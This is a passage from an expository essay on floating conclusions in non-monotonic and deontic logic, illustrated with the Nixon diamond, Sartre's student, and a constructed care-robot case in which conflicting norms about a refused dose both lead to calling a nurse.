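# Floating conclusions in machine ethics: shared verdicts from conflicting moral premises

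## Conflicting moral premises and the conclusion they share

A floating conclusion is a conclusion that two or more conflicting lines of reasoning reach. The term comes from the branch of logic that deals with incomplete information and rules that have exceptions. Prakken gives an everyday example in *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning*. Brygt Rykkje was born in Holland, which suggests that he is Dutch, but he has a Norwegian name, which suggests that he is Norwegian. If he cannot be both, these two arguments conflict. But the Dutch and Norwegians both tend to like ice skating, so Rykkje probably likes it whichever nationality he has. This conclusion seems reasonable even though each argument for it depends on a claim about his nationality that the other contradicts.

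The same pattern can arise when the premises are moral and the reasoner is a machine. Machine ethics studies whether machines should make moral decisions and which moral standards their designers should build into them. These decisions are often small. A care robot for elderly people needs a policy on how often to remind a resident to drink or take a tablet, how insistent to be, and how long to wait before telling a relative that the resident has not moved. Autonomy, privacy, physical health and the worries of relatives all bear on such policies, and thoughtful people rank them differently, as do moral theories. A utilitarian would weigh the harm of a missed tablet against the annoyance of the reminder, while someone who starts from rights would first ask whether the resident has agreed to reminders. A robot in a care home serves residents, families and staff at once. If its designers build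 in one ranking, everyone who holds a different one has to live with it, but building in all of them gives the robot inconsistent premises.

### Why classical logic fails here

Classical logic, the logic of mathematical proof, does not help when premises contradict each other. Suppose a patient has refused a dose, and the robot's premises include both "the refusal stands" and "the refusal does not stand". The first premise implies that either the refusal stands or the kitchen is on fire, since an "or" sentence is true whenever one of its halves is. Combined with the second premise, this implies that the kitchen is on fire. The same steps would prove any other sentence, including "the robot ought to give the dose" and "the robot ought to withhold the dose". Touretzky, Horty and Thomason point out in their 1987 conference paper, *A Clash of Intuitions*, that the only theory such premises generate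 contains every statement, which destroys whatever useful information the premises held.

One repair is to reason from consistent parts of the premises. A maximal consistent subset is a consistent part that would become inconsistent if any other premise were added. If the robot also holds that the patient is in room 12, its premises have two such subsets, one in which the refusal stands and one in which it does not, and both include the room number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) calls premises like the room number "innocent bystanders" because they belong to every maximal consistent subset and so are unaffected by the contradiction.

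Moral premises are mostly rules with exceptions, which conflict in particular cases but seldom contradict each other outright. A defeasible rule, or default, holds normally, but further information can defeat it. The standard example is that birds fly. Someone who knows only that Tweety is a bird may conclude that Tweety flies, but should withdraw that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. In classical logic, adding premises never removes a conclusion. Logics that allow this are called "non-monotonic". They usually also include strict rules, which have no exceptions, such as "every penguin is a bird".

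Some conflicts between defaults can be resolved on principle. The rule that penguins don't fly takes precedence over the rule that birds fly because it is more specific. In law, a higher-ranking statute overrides a lower one, and a later statute overrides an earlier one. In matters of fact, one source may be more reliable than another. Floating conclusions arise where no such principle resolves the conflict.

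### Extensions, and two ways of using them

Default logic, which Raymond Reiter published in 1980, analyzes conflicts of that kind using extensions. An extension is a largest coherent set of conclusions that the premises and defaults support. Horty (2002), in *Skepticism and floating conclusions*, explains that Reiter thought of defaults as adding plausible conclusions to the strictly logical conclusions of a body of knowledge. In simple cases, one can build an extension by hand, starting from the known facts and applying any default whose conclusion does not contradict what is already there, until no further default applies. When two defaults conflict, applying either one blocks the other, so the procedure can produce more than one extension.

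The textbook example is the Nixon diamond. Richard Nixon was a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are typically pacifists, and Republicans typically are not. One extension contains the conclusion that Nixon is a pacifist, and the other contains the conclusion that he is not. Neither default is more specific than the other.

Touretzky, Horty and Thomason introduced the terms now used for the two attitudes one can take to this conflict. A credulous reasoner accepts whatever holds in at least one extension. Horty notes the peculiar result that, without further restriction, a credulous reasoner faced with the diamond accepts both that Nixon is a pacifist and that he is not, but rejects neither claim and does not accept their conjunction, because no extension contains it. The reasoner can avoid this by settling on a single extension, as people often do, but the choice is arbitrary, and two reasoners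 with identical information may reach opposite conclusions. A sceptical reasoner accepts only what survives every unresolved conflict, and so draws no conclusion about whether Nixon is a pacifist. Touretzky and colleagues compare this with the first philosophical sceptics, who withheld judgement wherever anyone could give a reason for the opposite view.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, credulous reasoning suits practical choices because it lays out the options, and people can then choose among them using their preferences and values. Sceptical reasoning suits the question of what to believe. A machine that serves people who disagree fits neither description well. It has to act, which is a reason to settle on an extension, but the people disagree about the preferences and values that would guide the choice, so any extension it settles on will favour some of them.

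### Nixon as hawk and dove

The sceptic can't conclude whether Nixon is a pacifist. The computer scientist Matthew Ginsberg changed the example so that the sceptic is left with something more than the initial facts. Suppose that Republicans are normally hawks, who think military force is an appropriate response to any provocation, and that Quakers are normally doves, who think it is never appropriate. Nobody can be both, but hawks and doves both hold extreme positions on the use of force. One argument is then that Nixon is a Republican, therefore a hawk, and therefore politically extreme. A rival argument is that he is a Quaker, therefore a dove, and therefore politically extreme.

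Again there are two extensions, one containing "dove", "not a hawk" and "politically extreme", and the other containing "hawk", "not a dove" and "politically extreme". Both contain "politically extreme", but they share no argument for it. A floating conclusion is one that every extension supports, but through conflicting arguments, none of which belongs to every extension. Horty treats the last step, from hawk or dove to extreme, as strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia's version ends in "is political" and makes the last step also a default, but the floating structure is the same.

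A sceptic who accepts only arguments that belong to every extension learns nothing about Nixon beyond his religion and his party. One who accepts any conclusion that belongs to every extension also learns that Nixon is politically extreme. Ginsberg thought this second result obviously right, but Horty has argued that a sceptic may reasonably reject it.

Part of the difficulty is that "hawk" and "dove" are contraries: they cannot both be true of someone, but they can both be false. With "pacifist" and "not a pacifist", one has to be true. Schuster, Broersen and Prakken (2023), in *On Floating Conclusions*, observe that the conflicting propositions behind a floating conclusion are always contraries. If Nixon had to be either a hawk or a dove, and all hawks and doves were extreme, his extremity would follow by ordinary proof by cases. But he might be neither. A man whose church and party pull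 him in opposite directions could well end up with moderate views on the use of force, and then both arguments fail at the middle step.

### A refused dose

A moral counterpart can be built from the same parts. The case is a constructed one and describes no existing robot. A care robot brings a patient a dose of medicine. The patient refuses it, and missing the dose is dangerous. Two defaults apply:

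- When a patient refuses treatment, the refusal normally stands. Call this conclusion H.
- When missing a treatment is dangerous, somebody should normally override the refusal. Call this conclusion O.

H and O cannot both hold. Neither default is more specific than the other, since many refusals are harmless and many dangerous omissions involve no refusal. The robot also has no ranking of the two, because the people it serves rank them differently.

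Both conclusions lead to a further one, that the robot should call the nurse (N). If the refusal stands, a person must confirm it, and if somebody should override it, only a person may do so. If both steps to N are treated as strict, one extension contains H and N and the other contains O and N, so N is a floating conclusion. A robot that accepts whatever every extension supports would call the nurse and leave open whether the patient's refusal stands.

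The two defaults may well belong to different people. Suppose the patient's daughter holds that refusals stand and the ward doctor holds that danger overrides them. Each is a party, meaning a person, group or moral theory whose norms the machine must take into account. Calling the nurse is a shared verdict, meaning an action that every party's norms recommend or permit, whatever their reasons. Here both parties' norms recommend it. The daughter and the doctor need not agree on anything else about the case, and each may think the other's reason for calling the nurse is a bad one.

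H and O are contraries, as "hawk" and "dove" are, so both can be false. Perhaps the right course is to wait a quarter of an hour and offer the dose again, in which case the refusal would, for now, neither stand nor need to be overridden. N would then need support from something other than H or O. This example also differs from Ginsberg's because it ends in something a machine ought to do, while his ends in a belief about a man. Logicians framed the problem almost entirely in terms of belief, so applying it to decisions about action needs a separate argument.

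### The origin of the name

The problem arose in work on inheritance networks, an early way of storing general knowledge in a computer. The nodes in a network stand for individuals and classes, and the links mean "normally, these are those" or "normally, these are not those". Properties pass along the links, so dogs have lungs because they are mammals. More specific classes can be exceptions. For example, elephants are grey but royal elephants are not, so Clyde, a royal elephant, is not grey. Some early programs answered questions by looking for the shortest path through the network. Touretzky and colleagues report that on the Nixon diamond, these programs either picked an answer arbitrarily or returned both answers.

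Later theories of inheritance shared a few principles, set out in *On Principles and Problems of Defeasible Inheritance* (Schlechta and Makinson, 1992). A contradiction should stay local and not spread to the whole network. More specific information should override less specific information, and where neither side is more specific, the theory should treat both sides fairly. These principles leave room for quite different methods. One family works out all the extensions and compares them. A directly sceptical method instead builds a single cautious set of conclusions, cutting off both sides of a conflict as it goes.

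John Horty, Richmond Thomason and David Touretzky presented their directly sceptical method, the best known of its kind, at a conference in 1987 and published it in full in 1990. Horty recalls that Ginsberg objected from the audience with the hawk-and-dove example, which later appeared in Ginsberg's 1993 textbook. The objection was that a single coherent set of arguments cannot contain both arguments for Nixon's extremity, because they conflict, and that including only one would require an arbitrary choice, which a sceptic is supposed to avoid. If the set contains neither, it does not support a conclusion that Ginsberg thought anyone would draw.

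The name "floating conclusion" came a little later, from Makinson and Schlechta's *Floating Conclusions and Zombie Paths* (1991). It suggests a conclusion that floats above the conflicting arguments for it. Floating conclusions are one of the "two deep difficulties" for the directly sceptical approach mentioned in the article's subtitle. The other is the zombie path, an argument that the reasoner no longer accepts but that can still undermine an otherwise unchallenged argument. Makinson and Schlechta concluded that a sceptic should look for the conclusions that all extensions share, even where the extensions share no supporting argument. A year later Schlechta and Makinson reported a more general result. Under a weak technical condition, no directly sceptical definition with a fixed, finite number of truth values can exactly reproduce the results of comparing the extensions.

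The same objection also applies to the refused dose. A directly sceptical method accepts neither H nor O because they conflict, so it never derives N. The robot would then have no reason to call the nurse, although both defaults lead to calling her.

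## How a floating conclusion is derived

The care robot can derive N (it should call the nurse) if it works through each way of settling the conflict between H (the refusal stands) and O (somebody should override it), then keeps the conclusions they all share. If it first discards everything in dispute, it can no longer derive N. This holds in three quite different formalisms: maximal consistent subsets, default logic and formal argumentation.

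### Maximal consistent subsets

Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor published an approach to inconsistent premises in 1970 that uses maximal consistent subsets. To apply it to the refused dose, one can write the robot's position as five sentences:

- H
- O
- If H, then N
- If O, then N
- Not both H and O

H, O and the last sentence cannot all be true, but any two of them are consistent with each other and with the two conditionals. The robot therefore has to drop exactly one of the three, which gives three maximal consistent subsets:

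- Without O, the robot keeps H and "if H, then N", which together entail N.
- Without H, it keeps O and "if O, then N", which also entail N.
- Without the constraint, it keeps both H and O, and N follows from either.

N follows from all three subsets, but the only sentences they share are the two conditionals. These don't entail N, since both are true if H, O and N are all false. The robot therefore has to draw conclusions from each subset and then compare the conclusions. If it keeps only the common premises and reasons from those, it can't derive N.

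The subset without the constraint is odd, because without the constraint there is no conflict to resolve. A designer who thinks the constraint is beyond dispute can require every subset to contain it. That leaves two subsets, and N still follows from each, but not from what they have in common.

In practice the robot would derive H and O from two facts, that the patient refuses (R) and that missing the dose is dangerous (D). One could write its defaults as ordinary conditionals, such as "if D, then O", and let the robot drop them when they clash. But *A logic for reasoning with inconsistent knowledge* (2024) points out that an ordinary conditional such as "if D, then O" is equivalent to "if not O, then not D". If the ward doctor told the robot that nobody should override the refusal, the robot could infer that missing the dose is not dangerous. The paper's own example is the rule that someone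 who owns a driving licence may drive a car. Someone who has been drinking may not drive, but it does not follow that they have no licence. The paper concludes that a logic of this kind probably suits information from several unreliable sources better than it suits defaults, for which the paper suggests default logic.

### The two extensions in default logic

In the logic that Reiter (1979) proposed in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, a default is a rule of inference, so it runs in one direction only. It has three parts, which the lecture slides *Reiter’s logic for default reasoning* call the prerequisite, the justifications and the consequent. The reasoner must have derived the prerequisite, and the justifications must be consistent with what it believes. It may then add the consequent. With the prerequisite before the colon and the consequent after the slash, the robot's two defaults are:

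- R : H / H
- D : O / O

The facts, F, are R, D, the two conditionals leading to N, and the constraint that H and O cannot both hold.

The general definition of an extension has to be stricter than the procedure for simple cases, because a default applied early may rest on an assumption that a later default contradicts. Reiter's solution was to start from a candidate set of beliefs, E, and test it. The slides give the test as a series of stages, where Th(X) means everything that follows from X in classical logic:

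- E₀ = F
- Eᵢ₊₁ = Th(Eᵢ), plus the consequent of every default whose prerequisite is in Eᵢ and whose justifications E does not contradict

E is an extension if the union of the stages is exactly E. The prerequisite must appear at an earlier stage, which prevents circular reasoning, but the consistency check uses the finished set.

One candidate extension is the set of everything that follows from F and H. This set contains "not O" because of the constraint. At the first stage, R is available and nothing in the candidate contradicts H, so the robot adds H. The other default's prerequisite, D, is also available, but "not O" in the candidate blocks that default. At the next stage, N and "not O" follow from H and the facts. These stages rebuild the candidate, so it is an extension. The same steps with O in place of H produce another extension.

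No other candidate matches what the stages produce. Suppose the candidate contains only what follows from F, so that the robot takes no side. Nothing in it contradicts H or O, so both defaults apply and the stages produce more than the candidate contains. Suppose instead that the candidate includes both H and O. It is then inconsistent and contains every sentence, including "not H" and "not O". These block both defaults, so the stages produce less than the candidate contains.

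One extension contains H, "not O" and N, and the other contains O, "not H" and N. Their intersection contains N but neither H nor O, so a sceptical robot that accepts whatever every extension contains will call the nurse.

The intersection also contains "H or O", because each extension contains either H or O. This second floating conclusion is more doubtful than N, because it rules out waiting a quarter of an hour and offering the dose again, which the facts do not rule out. Doerpmund (2013), in *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning*, points out that the intersection of the extensions is not itself an extension, because it leaves some applicable defaults unapplied. A sceptic's beliefs therefore do not form a complete position in the logic.

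### Why "H or O" does not trigger the defaults

Horty compares the derivation of a floating conclusion with constructive dilemma, the classical rule that if B or C is true, and each implies A, then A is true. The comparison seems to allow a shorter derivation, in which the robot is given "H or O" as a fact and reasons by cases, since it ends up with that sentence anyway.

This works if the steps to N are strict, but not if they are defaults. A designer might well want defaults, since the robot has no need to call a nurse who is already at the bedside. The rules are then H : N / N and O : N / N. If the robot still starts from R and D, N remains a floating conclusion, because each extension contains one of the two prerequisites.

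Now suppose that the robot knows nothing about R or D, and the doctor phones to say that either the refusal stands or somebody should override it, but she is not yet sure which. In *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025), a default is triggered when its prerequisite is proved, and "H or O" proves neither H nor O, so neither default applies. The theory's only extension contains "H or O" and its logical consequences, which do not include N, although most people would say that the robot should call the nurse in either case.

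This affects what a machine needs to store. Suppose a robot has compared its extensions, saved the intersection and deleted the conflicting defaults. Its designers then add one rule that it should normally record a refusal that stands, and another that it should normally record a refusal that somebody should override. If the robot still had R, D and the original defaults, it would conclude in both extensions that it should record the refusal. It can't conclude this from "H or O" alone, so a sceptical machine has to keep the rules it is undecided about.

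One way to restore reasoning by cases is to make the conditional itself the consequent of a default with no prerequisite, roughly "normally, if H then N". The robot can then apply this default and its counterpart for O without proving either H or O on its own, and combine the two conditionals with "H or O" to reach N. But this also lets the robot reverse the conditionals again. If it learned that it need not call the nurse because she was already at the bedside, it could infer that the refusal does not stand.

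### Arguments and attacks

Phan Minh Dung's theory of argumentation, published in 1995, ignores most of what arguments say and considers only which arguments attack which. An argument attacks another if it conflicts with the other's conclusion or with a step on the way to it. Prakken notes that many non-monotonic logics can be restated in this form. Besides the undisputed facts, the robot has four arguments:

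| Argument | Content | Attacked by |
|---|---|---|
| A | The patient refuses, so the refusal stands (H) | B |
| A+ | A, so the robot should call the nurse (N) | B |
| B | Missing the dose is dangerous, so somebody should override the refusal (O) | A |
| B+ | B, so the robot should call the nurse (N) | A |

*An argumentation system for reasoning with conflict-minimal paraconsistent ALC* (2014) sets out Dung's definitions, which depend on defence. A set of arguments defends an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument. A preferred extension is a largest set that contains no internal attacks and defends all its members. The robot's arguments have two preferred extensions, one consisting of A and A+ with the facts and the other of B and B+ with the facts. Both contain an argument for N.

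The grounded extension is more cautious. To build it, one starts with the arguments that nothing attacks, adds any arguments that these defend, and repeats this until nothing more can be added. Each of the robot's four arguments has an attacker, and the facts attack none of them, so the grounded extension contains only the facts and no argument for N.

A+ and B+ do not attack each other, since they have the same conclusion, but a coherent set cannot contain just these two because they cannot defend themselves. B attacks A+, and neither A+ nor B+ attacks B. *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic* (2024) proves more generally that complete extensions, which include the grounded and preferred ones, always contain the sub-arguments of their members. A complete extension containing A+ and B+ would therefore also have to contain A and B, which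 attack each other.

Even a reasoner that uses preferred extensions will miss N if it accepts only the arguments that all the extensions share, as the stricter of the two sceptics in the Nixon example does. Horty writes ∗Φ for the conclusions of a set of arguments Φ, and ⋂ for what all the sets have in common. The stricter policy is then ∗(⋂Φ), and the policy that yields N is ⋂(∗Φ). *Dialogue-based Explanations for Logical Reasoning using Structured Argumentation* (2025) relies on a lemma that if every argument belongs to at least one preferred extension, the arguments shared by all the preferred extensions are exactly the grounded ones. The robot's arguments satisfy this condition, so the stricter policy accepts only the grounded arguments.

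The meaning of the premises can also give a reason to accept conclusions that rest on different arguments. The 2014 paper deals with a language for describing classes and their members, and with interpretations that allow contradictions but keep them to a minimum. It shows that a conclusion holds in all of these interpretations exactly when every stable extension contains an argument for it, though the argument may differ from one extension to the next. (A stable extension attacks every argument outside it, as both of the robot's preferred extensions do.)

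### Why directly sceptical methods miss floating conclusions

Horty, Thomason and Touretzky's 1990 method builds arguments link by link and evaluates them as it goes, so it discards A and B when they conflict and never constructs A+ or B+.

In 1992 Lynn Stein, whom Horty quotes, reached a verdict similar to Makinson and Schlechta's, but put it in terms of soundness and completeness. A theory that accepts one of the arguments for a floating conclusion is unsound, because that argument is not in every extension, and a theory that rejects them all is incomplete.

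Schlechta and Makinson's general result is that no directly sceptical definition with a fixed number of truth values can match the intersection of extensions. This counts against the natural repair, which is to label A+ and B+ "disputed" instead of discarding them, and to accept N when it has enough disputed support. A variation on the refused dose shows why. Suppose O no longer leads to N, but there is an unrelated conflict about whether the patient has fallen. A floor sensor suggests that he has, in which case the robot should call the nurse, while a camera suggests that he is sitting safely in his chair. N again has two disputed arguments, one from H and one from the fall. But one extension now combines O with the camera's evidence and contains no argument for N, so N is not in the intersection.

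The labels are the same in both cases, but N is a floating conclusion only in the original case. To tell the cases apart, the method would have to record which side of which conflict each argument depends on. Schlechta and Makinson ask how a directly sceptical method could do this. The amount to record grows with the number of conflicts, so a fixed set of labels is eventually too small.

Cutting arguments off early can also make a reasoner less cautious. Prakken illustrates the zombie problem with Dixon, a Quaker and a Republican who lives in Chicago. Living in Chicago is a reason to think he has a gun, but being a pacifist would be a stronger reason to think he doesn't. The directly sceptical method abandons the argument that Dixon is a pacifist because his being a Republican counts against it. Nothing then opposes the argument from Chicago, so the method concludes that he has a gun. A reasoner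 that compared the extensions would leave the question open.

The same choice arises in defeasible logic, a family of rule-based systems that Donald Nute originated. *Interdefinability of Defeasible Logic and Logic Programming under the Well-Founded Semantics* (Maier, 2011) examines two of these systems, NDL and ADL. Both give each set of rules exactly one model, which sorts statements into well-founded, unfounded and ambiguous. NDL "blocks" ambiguity, as Horty, Thomason and Touretzky's method does. When two rules conflict and neither has priority, it treats both conclusions as refuted. ADL "propagates" ambiguity, so anything that depends on an unresolved conflict is itself unresolved.

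Neither NDL nor ADL derives N. In the refused-dose example, with H and O declared incompatible, Maier's definitions make both unfounded in NDL. N is then unfounded too, because every rule for it requires H or O. In ADL, H, O and N are all ambiguous.

The difference would affect what the robot does if it had one more rule. Suppose that the steps from H and O to N are defaults, and that at night the robot normally need not call the nurse. In NDL, N has lost its support, so nothing opposes the night rule. The robot therefore concludes that it need not call her, even though both sides of the dispute about the refusal favour calling her. ADL leaves it ambiguous whether the robot must call her. Default logic produces four extensions, two with N and two with its negation, so a sceptic again draws no conclusion. Grounded semantics also yields no conclusion here. As Prakken observes, a sceptic can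 reject floating conclusions without facing the zombie problem.

### The cost of checking every extension

Methods that build a single set of conclusions are attractive in practice mainly because they are fast. Maier notes that some defeasible logics run in time proportional to the size of the rule set, although these are simpler relatives of NDL and ADL that cannot detect circular arguments. A program can also compute the grounded extension in polynomial time, which is time bounded by a fixed power of the number of arguments.

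Comparing extensions can take much longer. Each independent two-way conflict doubles the number of extensions, so ten conflicts give 1,024 and thirty give more than a billion. A robot that could check a million extensions a second would need almost 18 minutes for thirty conflicts. A single large conflict can also produce many extensions. Doerpmund's example is a lottery with a million tickets, one of which must win. If the reasoner assumes by default that each ticket loses, it gets a million extensions, each with a different winner.

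A program need not list every extension, but no known shortcut works in all cases. Georg Gottlob showed in 1992 that for propositional default logic, which has no quantifiers such as "all" and "some", deciding whether a sentence belongs to every extension is Π₂ᵖ-complete. It is therefore among the hardest problems in Π₂ᵖ, a class generally believed to lie beyond NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The program has to search through combinations of defaults for an extension without N, and for each combination test what follows in classical logic and what is consistent, which can itself be hard. The credulous question, whether at least one extension contains the sentence, is complete for the mirror-image class, Σ₂ᵖ.

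The difficulty remains even in a simpler language. Schlechta and Makinson report that in inheritance networks, which cannot express "and", a program can find a single extension efficiently if it builds arguments upwards from the starting node. But finding what all the extensions have in common is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

These results describe the worst case, but a robot with two defaults would have its answer immediately. It could also ignore conflicts that don't affect the nurse. Existing software can handle part of the derivation. *Structure-Preserving Uncertainty Propagation in First-Order Proof Search* (2026) compares several systems, including the software library TweetyProject. Its modules for default logic and a related formalism return extensions or classify conclusions as warranted, rejected or undecided. A designer who has the extensions only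 needs to find the conclusions they all share.

With larger rule sets, a robot with a deadline may not have time to check every extension. One extension without N shows that N is not a sceptical conclusion, but finding N in the first thousand extensions does not show that the rest contain it. If the robot runs out of time, it can report only that it has not established N. It could compute the grounded extension first, since every preferred extension contains everything in it, and use the remaining time to look for floating conclusions. But in the refused-dose case the grounded extension contains only the facts, so a robot that stopped there would have no reason to call the nurse.

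Designers could avoid some of this by working out foreseeable conflicts in advance and storing the results, but they would have to repeat the work whenever the rules changed. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* states that, in a modified version of default logic, adding defaults never removes a credulous conclusion. Adding defaults can, however, remove a sceptical conclusion. For example, someone might add the default that after a refusal the robot should normally wait and offer the dose again. If this were incompatible with both H and O, there would be a third extension with no reason to call the nurse, and N would no longer be a floating conclusion.

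## From shared beliefs to shared obligations

Nixon cannot be both a hawk and a dove, so at least one of the arguments about him is mistaken, and more information about his views would show which. Conflicting obligations may be different, because someone may really have two obligations that they cannot both meet. In that case, no further information would show that one of the obligations never existed.

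The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* retells the usual example, the story of Jean-Paul Sartre's student. The student's brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and the student wanted to avenge him and fight forces he regarded as evil. But his mother lived with him, and he was her one consolation. Sartre describes him as torn between two kinds of morality. Devotion to his mother was narrow but certain to do some good, while the war was a much wider cause in which his efforts might achieve nothing.

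The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a case a genuine moral dilemma if someone ought to do each of two actions, can do either but not both, and neither requirement overrides the other. Many conflicts don't meet the last condition. People should return what they borrow, but not if it is a weapon and its owner has gone out of his mind. In other conflicts, one requirement takes priority but the person can't tell which. These "epistemic" conflicts resemble the puzzle about Nixon, and everyone agrees that they occur. Philosophers disagree about whether there are also conflicts in which neither requirement overrides the other.

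The refused-dose example becomes a conflict of this kind if its letters stand for actions. Let H be letting the refusal stand, O having somebody override it, and N calling the nurse. The daughter thinks the robot ought to do H, and the doctor thinks it ought to do O. As long as they act for themselves, each knows what to do, even if they get in each other's way. If a robot adopts both sets of norms, their disagreement becomes a conflict within a single agent.

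A fixed ranking of the norms would remove the conflict, but it is hard to defend because, as the philosopher W. D. Ross pointed out, preventing harm sometimes matters more than keeping a promise and sometimes less. A ranking also cannot help when one norm conflicts with itself. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp makes a mother choose which of her two children will live, and says that both will die if she refuses. She has the same reason to save each child.

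### Why standard deontic logic has no room for conflicts

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. Goble (2009), in *Normative Conflicts and The Logic of 'Ought'*, observes that conflicts between norms seem common but are logically impossible in the standard system. To prove the impossibility, let J mean that the student joins the Free French forces, M that he stays with his mother, and Ought(J) that he ought to join.

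1. Ought(J).
2. Ought(M).
3. He cannot do both, so doing M means not doing J.
4. Ought(not J). This follows from 2 and 3 by *inheritance*, the principle that if an action is obligatory, so is anything it necessarily involves.
5. It is not the case that Ought(not J). This follows from 1 by *consistency*, the principle that no action is both obligatory and forbidden.

Lines 4 and 5 contradict each other. A second proof uses *aggregation*, the principle that someone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both. Therefore the student ought to join and stay. But "ought" implies "can", and he can't do both.

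*Tolerating Deontic Conflicts by Adaptively Restricting Inheritance* (Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus, 2012) shows that giving up only consistency leads to what logicians call deontic explosion, in which a single conflict makes everything obligatory. Aggregation turns Ought(J) and Ought(not J) into an obligation to do J and not J. A contradiction entails every sentence, so by inheritance everything else becomes obligatory too. A care robot with one conflict about a tablet would then have a duty to wake every resident at three in the morning.

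There are three obvious ways to stop conflicting obligations from implying that everything is obligatory. A logic can block the derivation of everything from a contradiction, restrict aggregation, or restrict inheritance. Goble developed a group of logics that restrict inheritance. In these, an obligation to do A passes to the consequences of A only if A is also permitted, meaning that no obligation conflicts with it.

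This restriction is too strong for the refused dose. The robot ought to call the nurse by inheritance, because both H and O involve calling her. But H and O conflict, so neither obligation extends to N, and the robot misses N much as it would with a directly sceptical method. Strasser and colleagues also object that users of Goble's logics have to add the permissions by hand, and a mistake can bring the explosion back. Their own logics assume that as few obligations as possible are in conflict. They chose a version that takes more computation because it yields Ought(A or B) from incompatible obligations to do A and to do B. This version would also recover N, because the fewest conflicts result from treating only H or only O as conflicted, and in either case the other obligation extends to N.

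### Smith's two obligations

A logic can easily block explosion by proving very little, so it also has to allow the inferences that people rightly make. Nair's *Consequences of Reasoning with Conflicting Obligations* begins with a case that he traces to the philosophers Bas van Fraassen, John Horty and Lou Goble. Smith's country requires him to fight in the army or perform alternative public service. His pacifist religion requires him not to fight. It seems to follow that he ought to perform the alternative service.

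Neither the law nor Smith's religion alone requires alternative service. The law would let him fight, and his religion, as the example describes it, has no rule about public service. Alternative service is still a shared verdict in the weaker sense, since both sets of norms permit it, and it is the only way to satisfy both. A machine that considered each set of norms separately and looked only for what they all recommend would not find it.

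Nair pairs this case with one about a speed limit. By inheritance, if drivers ought to stay below fifty miles an hour, they ought to stay below a hundred. Both inferences look harmless, but together they produce an explosion, by the same steps that led from a contradiction about the refusal to a conclusion about a kitchen fire. Suppose the robot ought to give the dose and also ought not to. Because it ought to give the dose, it ought to give the dose or sound the fire alarm. Because it also ought not to give the dose, it ought to sound the alarm.

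Nair proves that no logic in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion can keep both inferences and avoid this result. The proof needs only two properties that all such logics have: adding premises never removes a conclusion, and using an earlier conclusion as a premise never allows a new conclusion. Nair therefore works out obligations from the reasons behind them.

### Van Fraassen's proposal and Horty's two logics

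Van Fraassen proposed a theory of this kind in 1973, and Nair sets out an equivalent version. It starts with the things the agent has good reason to do, where a good reason is one that is no worse than any reason incompatible with it. Ought(A) holds if A follows from at least one maximal consistent subset of them. Nair suggests thinking of these things as goals. Each subset then contains as many goals as a single plan can achieve, and the agent's obligations are the steps in such plans.

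The student has two plans, one with J and one with M. He therefore ought to join and ought to stay, but no plan includes both, so he has no obligation to do both, and the conflict does not make every act obligatory. For Smith, "fight or serve" is compatible with "do not fight", so he has a single plan, which includes serving.

The theory also deals with the fire alarm. "Give the dose or sound the alarm" follows from the plan in which the robot gives the dose, but neither plan includes sounding the alarm. Smith's inference works because the law itself contains the choice between fighting and serving, whereas the robot arrived at its choice only by weakening another obligation.

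In *Reasoning with Moral Conflicts* (2003), Horty developed van Fraassen's idea using norms that work like defaults, and compared two definitions of what an agent ought to do:

- On the *conflict account*, Ought(A) holds if at least one extension contains A.
- On the *disjunctive account*, Ought(A) holds if every extension contains A.

These are the credulous and sceptical attitudes, applied to obligations. The results for the three cases are:

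| Possible obligation | Conflict account | Disjunctive account |
|---|---|---|
| The student joins | Yes | No |
| The student stays | Yes | No |
| The student does both | No | No |
| The student does one or the other | Yes | Yes |
| Smith performs alternative service | Yes | Yes |
| The robot calls the nurse | Yes | Yes |

The disjunctive account, named after the fourth row, holds that someone who has reason to do A and reason to do B, but cannot do both, ought to do A or B. Brink (1994) defends the same view within moral philosophy in *Moral conflict and its structure*. He accepts that some conflicts are insoluble, but holds that the only obligation in them is to satisfy one or other of the conflicting claims.

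This account is attractive partly because it preserves the standard principles. If every extension contains A and every extension contains B, then every extension contains both, so aggregation holds. Inheritance holds because each extension contains whatever follows from its contents. Consistency holds because no extension contains both A and "not A". Of these three principles, the conflict account preserves only inheritance, but it represents both of the student's obligations.

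A designer does not have to choose between the accounts to get N, since on both accounts the robot ought to call the nurse. But on the conflict account, the robot also has an obligation to let the refusal stand and another to have somebody override it. The robot therefore needs a further rule for handling obligations it can't fulfil together.

### Shared disjunctions and shared actions

On the disjunctive account, two quite different obligations float in the refused-dose case, one to do H or O and the other to do N.

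The first kind of floating obligation is available in every conflict, because joining any requirement from one extension to any requirement from the other with "or" gives a result that both extensions contain. Sometimes that result is empty. If Smith's country had offered no alternative to the army, the disjunctive account would require him to fight or not to fight, which he could not fail to do. "Join or stay" has a little more content, since it rules out the student leaving for South America on his own, but it doesn't help him with the choice he is worried about. Similarly, a robot told to do H or O has to pick one to comply, and so has to side with the daughter or the doctor.

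N requires no such choice, so it is the kind of floating obligation that a machine serving people with different moral views can use.

The logic does not distinguish the two, because both belong to every extension. The word "or" doesn't distinguish them either, because logically equivalent sentences can have very different forms. "Call the nurse" is equivalent to "call the nurse and let the refusal stand, or call the nurse and don't let it stand". Conversely, a programmer could define "resolve the refusal" as doing H or O, which would make the disjunction look like a single action.

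The designer therefore has to supply a list of actions the robot can carry out as they stand, which these logics leave out. A workable test is to include an action only if the parties don't disagree about the choices it leaves open, though this test comes from applying the logic to machines and not from the logicians. Calling the nurse passes because the daughter and the doctor don't care whether the robot uses the bell or the phone. Resolving the refusal fails because they disagree about how to resolve it.

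### Posting the letter or burning it

Shared actions also produce unwanted obligations. In 1941 the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross raised a puzzle about imperatives, now called Ross's paradox. If someone ought to post a letter, inheritance implies that they ought to post it or burn it. Burning the letter satisfies this second obligation, although it makes the first impossible to fulfil.

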